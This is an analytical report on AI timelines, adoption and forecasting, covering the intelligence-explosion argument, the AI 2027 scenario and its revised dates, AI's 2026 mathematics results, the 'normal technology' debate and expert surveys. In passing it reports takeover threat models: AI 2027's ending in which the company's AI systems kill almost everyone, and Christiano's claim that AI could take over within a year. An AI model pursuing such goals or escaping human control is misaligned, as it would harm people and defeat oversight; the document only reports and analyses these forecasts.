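A study could follow the same workers from the month they first try AI, count how often they bring it up unprompted, and measure AI's effects from work records instead of the workers' memories. The researchers could then show a random half of them what current tools can do with tasks from their own jobs. If those workers used AI much more afterwards, Mowshowitz's explanation would gain support. Outages would be an easy way to test dependence, since only people who rely on a tool fall behind without it.

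Until somebody runs such a study, the best guess depends on the group. The two thirds of workers who either don't use AI regularly or save less than an hour a week with it have had little to get used to, though Mowshowitz may be right that some of them could gain much more. Normalisation is a plausible explanation for the 9% who save a working day or more each week, since a lack of benefit can't be the reason if they talk about AI less than they did when they started.

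### No event to prompt a decision

Once people are no longer dazzled by a tool, they can judge it by how well it works, but they may never stop to decide whether they want the change. A school might allow software that corrects spelling, then software that improves sentences, then software that suggests an outline, and eventually software that drafts the essay. Each step is small, so the teachers never meet to discuss it, although they certainly would have if the school had gone from spelling correction to essay drafting overnight.

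Governments face a similar difficulty. Moore and colleagues cite earlier research showing that policy tends to advance during "windows of opportunity", when the public focuses on a problem. If people judge each advance only against the last one, they may never focus on the total change, however large it becomes, and policy may not advance.

Sarma and colleagues observe that AI systems have passed professional examinations, reached the top of benchmarks meant to last for years and gained users very quickly, and that policy did not change dramatically after any of these milestones. They wrote this in early 2026, before the US government acted on advanced AI that summer. They also offer reasons for this other than normalisation: it is hard to specify in advance which ability should count, experts dispute its significance when it arrives, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody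 could foresee. Some of the milestones may not have called for a new policy, since passing a bar examination, for example, doesn't make a system able to run a law practice.

Even the arrival of AGI may have no clear date, though many people expect it to be unmistakable. Willison (2026) quotes the novelist Robin Sloan, who believes that AGI is already here and adds, "When exactly it arrived, we'll never know." A commenter on *AGI is Here* relays the philosopher Toby Ord's comparison to hikers climbing into a cloud. They can't say when they entered it, but at some point they need to rope themselves together so that nobody gets lost. If they wait until everyone agrees they are inside, they may already have lost somebody.

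Warnings can also come to seem ordinary. In the same discussion, one reader argues that the forum has carried so many alarming posts about AI that one more adds almost nothing to awareness, and says the constant reminders drove him and a friend away. A second reader fears that declaring AGI too early will leave people underwhelmed and less inclined to listen next time. He would rather describe what AI could do three years ago, last year and last month. This gives people a fixed point for comparison, as the 1981–1990 temperatures did for the weather, even if they disagree about what counts as AGI.

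## Why many people expect a sudden transformation

People who expect AI to bring a sudden transformation usually reason that if machines can do research, they can help design better machines, which will do research faster still. This idea is older than any AI company, but companies and the news have since given people other reasons to expect a turning point.

### Machines that design better machines

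The British mathematician I. J. Good published an argument for a sudden transformation in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, in what Good called an "intelligence explosion". He thought somebody would probably build the first ultraintelligent machine before 2000. After that, he thought, people would never need to invent anything else, as long as the machine told them how to control it.

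In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, popularised the word "singularity" in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He predicted that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He thought forecasting would fail once such intelligence existed, because it would be making the important decisions.

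Good's argument gives a reason to expect AI to keep improving but doesn't settle how fast. Better AI speeds up research, but the remaining problems get harder. Suppose AI's ability doubles in 12 months, and each later doubling takes a fixed proportion of the time the previous one took.

| Time for each doubling | First five doublings | First ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Half as long as the one before | 23 months | 24 months |
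| 10% shorter than the one before | 49 months | 78 months |
| The same | 60 months | 120 months |
| 20% longer than the one before | 89 months | 312 months |

In the first case, the sixth to tenth doublings together take about three weeks. Few outsiders would call that gradual, even though ability never jumps. The formula allows endless doublings within 24 months, so chip shortages or the time experiments take would have to slow growth at some point. People who disagree about sudden transformation largely disagree about which row is closest to the truth, and for how long.

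### *AI 2027* and its changing dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) turns this argument into a story about a fictional American company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the story, the company uses AI agents to speed up its own programming, and by March 2027 they code better than its best engineers. The company runs 200,000 copies of them, but progress in AI methods becomes only about four times as fast, because experiments still need computing power. By September, the company has AI that does research better than any human, and progress is about fifty times as fast. It develops superintelligence by the end of the year.

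Meanwhile, China steals one of the company's models, and neither country wants to slow down first. Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that he expects this rivalry to override normal safety concerns. In one ending, the company keeps racing and its AI systems eventually kill almost everyone. In the other, it slows down and people keep control.

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, explains in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, that the team chose what seemed most likely on the big questions but had to fill in details they knew were improbable. They thought the mechanism was much more likely than the specific events. He put the chance that AI systems would develop the particular goals described at perhaps 10% or 20%.

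Their dates were also less definite than the title suggests. They considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their medians, the dates by which they saw a 50% chance, were later. The table shows how their medians for three milestones changed. Here AGI means AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. An automated coder is AI good enough that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher is good enough that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

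| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

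The dates first moved later because progress was slower than in the scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised the estimate to 75%. In April 2026 the dates moved earlier. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) gave faster progress in coding as the main reason in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.

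By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had a simple way to forecast when an automated coder will arrive from how much AI speeds up programmers (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Kokotajlo estimates that AI doubles programmers' speed today, that the extra speed doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a factor of 20. The extra speed, which is the factor minus 1, must therefore grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or until May 2028. The date depends on the starting value, which is a judgement. A METR study found a factor of 1.04 to 1.2, probably an underestimate, while Anthropic's staff reported 4. Starting from 1.2 gives spring 2029, and starting from 4 gives autumn 2027.

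The largest change came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from this that AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level reached five months earlier than in the original scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo's model had given less than a 4% chance of reaching that speedup by November. All of the group's forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

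This forecast depends heavily on one uncertain figure. METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration from 1.3 to 3, and if AI causes 80% of it, AI's contribution at the bottom of that range is a factor of only about 1.2. Other evidence points to slower progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google on the length of real research tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. Estimates based on METR's benchmark were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, and those in *AI 2027* were more than 110 times too long. Both findings could be right, since AI that can only be trusted with short tasks may still speed up researchers who divide their work into small pieces, though it would be much harder for such AI to replace them.

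Several prominent researchers outside the group also expect major change soon. According to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Christiano said in November that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) reports a forecast by a co-founder of Google DeepMind. Christiano's forecast clearly rules out slow effects on society, but Legg's doesn't, because it is about what AI will be able to do.

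The case for sudden change is strongest within AI research itself. A handful of companies do most of that research, their staff are skilled at using AI, and they can adopt a new model the day it is ready, without waiting for hospitals or banks to reorganise. If AI takes over enough of the research before the remaining problems become too hard, capabilities could rise very quickly while adoption everywhere else continues at its usual pace.

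### Dates, promises and headlines

Most people hear about AGI through predicted dates. *AI 2027* opens by noting that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. A date is easier to repeat than a probability, and often nobody knows what probability it stands for. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* points out that some of Anthropic's statements suggest the company considered AGI by then more likely than not, while others are harder to interpret. It forecasts that the prediction will have clearly failed by mid-2027.

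Newspapers made the *AI 2027* forecasts sound more definite than they were. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists articles implying that the group had been confident about 2027. Some compared the year previously given as most likely with Kokotajlo's new median, which exaggerated the change in his view by about a year. The Guardian's headline said that an expert had delayed the timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity". Lifland's August forecast for an automated coder gave a 10% chance by June 2027, 50% by January 2030, and 90% only by October 2070, a range that no headline could easily convey.

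News favours events over gradual change. Johan Galtung and Mari Holmboe Ruge argued in *The Structure of Foreign News* (1965) that an event is more likely to become news if it fits between two issues of a newspaper. In their example, the building of a dam goes unnoticed but its inauguration does not. By the same reasoning, the launch of an AI product is more likely to become news than the gradual spread of AI tools through workplaces. When OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results in October 2026, Barker (2026) asked in *Mathspocalypse now* whether AI had made maths pointless, under a picture of a wrecking ball swinging towards the symbol for pi.

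Sociologists have studied how promises about technology affect its development. Borup, Brown and colleagues review this work in *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (2006). A promise can attract money and talented people, help firms coordinate, and persuade governments to support a field before it has produced much. Harro van Lente, who co-wrote the review, described how a promise can turn into a requirement once enough people believe in it. Researchers then have to deliver it, and it is risky for rivals to ignore it. The usual example is Moore's law, the forecast that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling. Chip makers planned their research around it partly because they expected competitors to do the same.

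Predicted dates for AGI may work in a similar way. If investors believe that AGI is three years away, they pay for data centres that make faster progress possible, while a company that predicts thirty years will struggle to raise as much. But technical obstacles remain whatever investors believe, and funding can disappear quickly when promises fail. Narayanan and Kapoor add that companies have strong reasons to declare some system AGI whether or not much has changed, because part of their market value may depend on having promised it.

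This helps explain why the expectation is so widespread, but it can't show that the expectation is wrong. Good and Vinge had no AI company to promote. Kokotajlo and Christiano call for a pause, which would hurt the companies that benefit most from excitement about AGI.

### How mathematics changed within months

The clearest recent example of abrupt change comes from mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the best single year had four. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous problem of all.

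Much of the change came on a single day, 6 October, when OpenAI published results on 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the results fully solved 63% of the problems and solved special cases of another 27%. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so the model did far more than search for exceptions.

This could happen so fast partly because very few people had to use the AI. OpenAI ran its own model on about 4,000 problems without waiting for any mathematics department to adopt it. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. Even if every failed attempt cost the same, the whole exercise would have cost $400,000 to $4 million.

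It also helps that computers can check many answers. Of the 372 results, 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a program verifies every step. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the first Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis ran to 17.4 million lines, far too many for a person to read, though Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000. Some answers are easy to check even without a formal proof. One open problem in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a grid of 1s and −1s with 668 rows and columns, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Finding one is extremely hard, but a laptop can compare all 222,778 pairs of rows almost instantly.

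Finally, mathematicians can use a proof without reorganising their work first, because it is already complete, like a picture that a publisher gets from an image generator. People had already done some of the preparation by stating the problems precisely. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes how the mathematician Thomas Bloom collected the problems of Paul Erdős, who often worded them ambiguously, and worked out the most sensible version of each.

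Mathematicians noticed the change at once, unlike the office workers who gradually stop noticing their AI tools. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer wrote that he was "stunned" to find one of his favourite techniques in the solutions to two very different problems. Tim Santens expected mathematical research to need a "massive transformation". That transformation will take longer than the proofs did, because departments still have to decide what to teach and what to reward. The effects outside mathematics will also take time. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the results, but thought that people who understood all the new ideas would find some.

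Few fields are as well suited to abrupt change.

| Field | Who has to use the AI | How people check an answer | What has to change before people benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A few laboratories | Often by computer | Little |
| Finding flaws in software | A few skilled teams | They test whether the attack works | Owners have to repair their systems |
| Discovering drugs | A few companies | Trials that take years | Regulators approve, doctors prescribe |
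| Teaching in schools | Millions of teachers and pupils | Slowly, through what pupils learn | Courses, exams and teacher training |
| AI research | A few companies | Experiments, some long and expensive | Little within those companies |

Software security could change abruptly for the worse, because an attacker can exploit a flaw immediately, while every owner of the software has to install a repair. Drug discovery is less likely to change as abruptly, because even a sudden rise in promising molecules would still have to go through clinical trials.

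AI research resembles mathematics except in how easily results can be checked. Researchers can quickly measure whether a change makes a model train faster, but they have a much harder time telling which questions deserve months of computing. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers, where it has improved rapidly, and its performance on open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the results. AI's progress in mathematics over the year therefore makes a sudden acceleration of AI research more plausible, but only for the parts where answers are easy to check.

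### The dispute between the two camps

In *AGI is not a milestone*, a 2025 essay in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AGI would have no obvious moment of arrival and no immediate effect. They contrast it with the atomic bomb, which clearly worked and whose use quickly changed world politics. When OpenAI released its o3 model in 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen considered it AGI, while others saw only a small improvement.

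Narayanan and Kapoor trace the confusion to three kinds of definition. Some define AGI by its effects, such as outperforming people at most economically valuable work, but no laboratory can test for that because it depends on what society allows AI to do. Others require humanlike understanding, which nobody can observe directly. Still others define it by performance on tests, which are easier to run, but a model can pass them and still be of little use. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people could recognise AGI only in retrospect, so a company's announcement of it would give businesses and governments nothing to act on.

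They also distinguish capability from power, the ability to change the world. An AI system may be able to design a medical experiment, but it can't carry one out on patients unless people let it. More capable AI would therefore not inevitably lead to loss of control, although this depends on companies and governments continuing to limit what AI is allowed to do.

The essay makes a good case against waiting for an announcement. It does less to rule out an intelligence explosion, which could happen whether or not people agree on a definition. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI might improve itself at an unbounded rate, that this could have some sudden effects, and that early warning systems are worth building.

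*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, an AI Futures Project essay by Scott Alexander, a doctor and blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and his colleagues, responds to the broader view that AI is a normal technology. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious users, when the boldest ones will determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital that wanted software to predict sepsis had to hold meetings, sign a contract and train its staff, but a doctor can simply ask a chatbot whether a treatment plan has any obvious problems. The essay cites surveys in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, 62% of programmers used AI for coding, and use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

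The legal surveys show a rise of 60 points in one year, which may reflect differences in their respondents or questions. In the Real-Time Population Survey, use at work rose by only about 7 points in two years. Still, the surveys show that many professionals start using AI without waiting for their institution's approval, even in fields where mistakes are dangerous.

Alexander and colleagues also doubt that hours of use measure importance. In April 2025 several news outlets suggested that the White House had used a chatbot to set its tariffs, because the formula matched what four leading models recommended. The government denied it, but if it were true, a few minutes of use would have affected world trade. Their doubt is fair, because workplace surveys could miss a single important decision.

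Their main reply is that the scenario needs only three groups to adopt AI quickly: AI companies, governments and armed forces. They also compare the expected progress to the slopes of Mount Everest, which are continuous but dangerously steep to ski. On the limits to how fast AI can learn from the real world, they note that self-driving cars took two decades to develop, while some teenagers can drive passably after ten or twenty hours. This comparison understates how long people take to learn, because teenagers have already spent years learning to see and move, but it does show that driving doesn't inherently take decades to learn.

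Some members of both camps spent two days at a workshop in July 2025 looking for firm disagreements about the near future. They found none, which led to the joint Asterisk essay. In it, Narayanan and Kapoor agree that the world would not be normal if somebody built and deployed "strong AGI" within ten years, but they don't think a laboratory could build it without a long period of learning from real use. They also accept that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

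Both camps predicted that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. They may not have been thinking of mathematics, but by the end of 2026 AI had solved problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. Although the camps shared this prediction, both had underestimated how quickly AI would improve.

The debate has since narrowed in some respects. Kapoor and colleagues now call advanced AI "transformative" and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they still think that people and organisations will limit how fast society changes. They published this on the same day that Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast to 2027. Both groups are trying to measure how much of AI research AI can do, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this is getting harder to measure.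 *Understanding AI as a social technology*, on the blog Programmable Mutter, offers a third view, that AI is better compared with markets and bureaucracies than with a mind.

### Using AI while worrying about it

Americans use AI widely but also worry about it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026) reports that 64% of adults hold this view, including majorities of both main parties, while only 8% say AI is developing too slowly. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, 2026) cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

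Many people who use generative AI are clearly also worried. If 73% of people are concerned and 60.8% use the tools, at least 34% are in both groups, which would be more than half of all users. This estimate is approximate because the usage figure covers only adults under 65.

People can judge today's chatbot by whether it helps with a letter or a spreadsheet and also fear what a much more capable system might do in ten years, without contradicting themselves. Giving up the chatbot would deprive them of a useful tool and barely slow AI development, just as cancelling one flight does little to slow climate change.

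The polls also don't show that most people expect a sudden transformation. Someone who is "somewhat concerned" about human survival may think disaster is very unlikely but still worth worrying about. A parent may say that AI is developing too fast only because her child's school has no rules for it yet.

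## What each picture does to forecasts

People who expect a sudden transformation usually forecast when AI will reach some level of ability, as *AI 2027* and its revisions do. Narayanan and Kapoor care more about when the economy will change. Someone who thinks AI will spread fast but stay ordinary would rather forecast how many people will use it in two years. Sarma and colleagues think much apparent disagreement comes from mixing up these targets. Some of it is real, though, and they note that people with similar training, working in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

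### Two dates, 69 years apart

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published in six leading AI venues. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. A separate question covered full automation of labour, defined as machines being able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. The combined forecast for that did not reach 50% until 2116.

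Both questions told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", so the 69 years between these dates shouldn't be read as the time society would need to adopt machines that could already do everything. Sarma and colleagues come close to reading it that way when they write that the later date requires economic deployment as well as capability. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation too, and the dates should be close together.

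Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and don't know what causes it. Some respondents may have thought about adoption despite being told not to. Before giving a forecast, those asked about occupations had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then name a job that would be among the last to be automated, which may have brought obstacles to mind. Only those asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

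Wording changed the answers even when the target stayed the same. Half the respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, while the other half gave the chance for fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For machines that can do every task, the 50% point was 17 years away with the first method and 34 years away with the second. Grace and colleagues gave the two equal weight because nobody knows which is more accurate.

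The date 2116 also depends on extrapolation. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves. But 2116 was 93 years away, and some people were asked about fixed periods of up to 50 years. If they gave less than a 50% chance after 50 years, their 50% date comes from extending the curve past their last answer. The 10% dates need much less extrapolation, and there the two forecasts are only ten years apart, at 2027 and 2037.

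*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (2017) also found this gap, in another sample. The 352 researchers it surveyed put full automation 122 years away, many decades after they expected machines to be able to do every task. The gap is good evidence that researchers respond very differently to two descriptions of nearly the same event, but it can't be used to estimate how long adoption would take.

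The survey is also older than its October 2025 publication date suggests, because the researchers answered it within a year of ChatGPT's release. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for tasks moved 13 years earlier and the date for occupations moved 48 years earlier, so the 2023 respondents may have changed their minds since. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still called the 2023 survey the most recent large survey of experts.

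A smaller but newer source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed roughly every month since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts: AI researchers, economists, staff of AI companies and policy specialists. Narayanan is a co-author. The institute puts the same questions to members of the public and to "superforecasters", people who have excelled in forecasting tournaments, and it pays prizes for accuracy.

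Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's views from April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Because experts gave a 20% chance that it would not happen, their overall chance reaches 50% only when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, around 2057.

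The panel's forecast of 2050 is close to the older survey's 2047, but it was for an easier target. Its AGI had to outperform nine in ten professionals at most non-physical work, while the machines in the 2023 survey had to do every task, including wiring a house. The panel was therefore more cautious than the AI researchers, at least before AI's mathematical results that autumn.

### From test scores to jobs

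In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. AI did become good at spotting many kinds of abnormality in scans. But Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* that American programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology training places in 2025, although regulators had by then cleared more than 700 AI tools for the field. Hinton told the *New York Times* that year that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

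Hinton forecast what AI would be able to do, but his advice was about jobs. Mousa cites a study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time reading images. If AI halved that time, each patient would need 18% less of a radiologist's time, and a 22% rise in patients would cancel the saving. Faster and cheaper scans make such a rise more likely. An American radiologist trains for at least five years after medical school, so hospitals that had taken the advice in 2016 would have been short of staff for years. This doesn't guarantee that radiologists will still have their jobs in 2036.

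Narayanan and Kapoor make a more general criticism in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam. They argue that this reveals little about whether it could practise law, because the exam mostly rewards remembered knowledge, which language models are best at. Testing whether a model sorts legal requests into the right area of law is easy, since there is a correct answer. Automating the preparation of court filings would change the profession far more, but a model's ability to do this is much harder to test because the work takes judgement and good lawyers disagree about strategy.

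Forecasting questions have a similar weakness. Their writers need an outcome that nobody can dispute, so they tend to choose something narrow. One question on the forecasting website Metaculus defines "human-machine intelligence parity" by exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters gave parity a 95% chance of arriving by 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor think the definition is so diluted that the answer has little bearing on whether AI will replace professional workers.

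The criticism is convincing for law and medicine but weaker for mathematics, where a hard test is closer to the real work. In 2025, some members of LEAP correctly took AI's gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and its rising scores on the FrontierMath benchmark as signs that it might soon solve one of the great open problems.

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather have developers build a product, give it to professionals in realistic conditions and measure how much it helps. Such trials come much closer to measuring the effect people want to know about. But they are slow, and METR's trial with programmers was out of date within about a year.

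### From weak effects to weak technology

The opposite mistake is to see how little the economy has changed and conclude that AI has stopped improving, or that hardly anybody uses it.

A small overall effect can come from a powerful tool that people rarely use or a weaker one that they use often, so the effect alone doesn't show which it is. American workers use AI for 5.3% of their hours and think it saves them 2.1% of their work time. A tool that saved a quarter as much time per hour of use would save the same total if they used it for 21% of their hours.

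Weak effects are just as poor a guide to capability. In 2025, one member of LEAP wrote that the two and a half years since ChatGPT's release did not justify expecting rapid progress over the next five years. Several forecasts from those years have since proved too low.

| Forecast | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, by the end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
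| Best score on OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks, by the end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| Best score on FrontierMath by the end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026: longest software task AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
| LEAP experts, 2025: chance that AI solves, or helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027 | 10% | Two solved by November 2026 |
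| AI researchers, 2023: time until AI can solve a long-standing problem in mathematics | 27 years | 3 years |

The first three rows come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The forecast for FrontierMath was almost exact, so these rows don't show that forecasters misjudge AI progress in general. Some forecasts, including those in *AI 2027*, have been too high.

The software forecast went out of date while the survey was still open. When the survey began on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours, but METR then tested a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which more than doubled it. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks at this success rate in 2030, while superforecasters expected it in 2028 and the public in 2037. If the record kept doubling every seven months, it would pass eight hours in early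 2027.

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven questions, the Millennium Prize Problems. Only one had been solved when LEAP asked about them. An expert on the panel cited the institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the rest. OpenAI released a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes how Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger solution on 20 November, the same day Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. By the next day, independent mathematicians had verified that proof with several checking programs.

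Events with a 10% chance do happen, so one surprise doesn't prove that the experts were badly calibrated, though it does worsen their score. The Brier score, a common scoring rule in which lower is better, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens. In that case, a forecast of 10% scores (1 − 0.1)², or 0.81, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25.

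Even in mathematics, an institution can take time to recognise what has become possible, so the experts' forecast could still be scored as correct. Murphy and colleagues wrote that the question resolves as "yes" only on a credible report from the Clay Mathematics Institute, and that if people claim to have had substantial help from AI, a panel of five mathematicians must agree. The institute's prize rules require two years to pass after publication. If it waited that long before saying anything, the official answer for 2027 would be "no".

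Forecasts for 2025 also went wrong in a way that fits the fast-but-ordinary view. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that forecasters were about right on benchmarks, but underestimated AI companies' revenue growth and overestimated how prominent a public concern AI would become. This is only one year, though, and revenue can grow because a few large customers spend heavily.

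### How much experts expect people to use AI

LEAP's forecasts of use have been more accurate so far than its forecast about mathematics. In 2025, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 4% of American working hours that year, 8% in 2027 and 18% in 2030. For 2030, a quarter of the experts expected 9% or less, and another quarter expected at least 30%.

| LEAP question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
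|---|---|---|---|
| Share of US working hours assisted by AI in 2030 | 18% | About the same | 10% |
| Private investment in AI worldwide in 2030 | $260 billion | About the same | $183 billion |
| Share of panel members who will say in 2030 that progress has been "rapid" | 23% | 14% | 26% |

People who gave high forecasts stressed that AI now comes with ordinary office software, while those who gave low forecasts stressed that organisations move slowly and that some jobs, such as plumbing, have little use for AI.

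The public expected much less use of AI than the experts did, but gave slightly more weight to "rapid" progress, meaning AI that can run a company as well as a highly competent chief executive and compress years of research into months. Many people may therefore picture a dramatic arrival of AI at some later date, and underestimate how much of it they will be using by then. However, the difference on rapid progress is only three points, and the answers are hard to interpret. Respondents estimated what share of the panel would choose each description in 2030, not how likely the description was to be true. For example, someone who is sure that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" may see no chance that most of the panel will.

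The forecasts of working hours are harder to judge because the data were later revised. Respondents saw a starting figure of 2% for September 2024, but the revision raised the estimate for late 2024 to 4.1%. The forecast of 4% for 2025 was almost certainly too low, because AI use had already reached that level and kept growing. Anyone who forecast 18% by expecting ninefold growth from 2% would have forecast 37% from the revised figure.

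AI's share of working hours was 6.3% in May 2026 and 5.3% in August, and both figures are compatible with 8% in 2027. To reach 18% by August 2030, the share would have to grow by about 28% a year from May's figure, roughly the same rate as from late 2024 to May. From August's figure, it would have to grow by 36% a year, more than twice the rate from late 2024 to August. One odd quarter can therefore make a forecast that seemed on track look too high.

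The panel expected far smaller changes in employment than in use. The median expert predicted that the number of white-collar jobs in the United States would grow by 2% between January 2025 and December 2030, compared with 6.8% if the recent trend continued. The experts were not asked how much of this slowdown AI would cause. The executives in the four-country survey also expected modest changes in jobs and productivity.

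Experts asked to compare AI in 2040 with earlier technologies most often chose a "technology of the century", such as electricity or the car. Among those who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the share who considered this the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%.

### Fitting a curve to American use

Two forecasters can use the same data to predict what share of Americans will use generative AI in August 2028 and still disagree, because they assume different ceilings on adoption. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 45% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in August 2024, and Harvard University's tracker gives 60.8% for August 2026.

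In the S-curve formula with ceiling K, a/(K − a) is the ratio of people who have adopted to people who eventually will but haven't yet. It equals exp(r(t − t0)), so it grows by the same factor every two years.

Suppose everybody will eventually use AI, so that K is 100%. The ratio of users to non-users was 45/55, or 0.82, in 2024 and 60.8/39.2, or 1.55, in 2026, so it grew by a factor of 1.90. If it grew by that factor again, it would reach 2.94 in 2028, and adoption would be 100 × 2.94/3.94, or about 75%.

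Now suppose that K is 65%. The ratio was 45/20, or 2.25, in 2024 and 60.8/4.2, or 14.5, in 2026, so it grew by a factor of 6.43. If it grew by the same factor over the next two years, it would reach 93 in 2028, and adoption would be 65 × 93/94, or about 64%.

| Ceiling | Ratio in 2024 | Ratio in 2026 | Growth factor | Ratio in 2028 | Adoption in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.82 | 1.55 | 1.90 | 2.94 | 75% |
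| 80% | 1.29 | 3.17 | 2.46 | 7.80 | 71% |
| 65% | 2.25 | 14.5 | 6.43 | 93 | 64% |

All three curves pass exactly through both data points, so they fit the data equally well. On the first curve, a quarter of the population has yet to adopt AI in 2028, while on the last, growth is almost over by then.

Only one S-curve passes through three points, so a third data point gives a single estimate of the ceiling, but a small survey error can change that estimate a lot. The survey found 54.6% in August 2025, which gives a ceiling of 68%. A survey of 5,000 people can easily be off by one percentage point, and if the true figure was 53.6%, the ceiling would be 78%. If it was 52.6%, no ceiling below 100% would fit.

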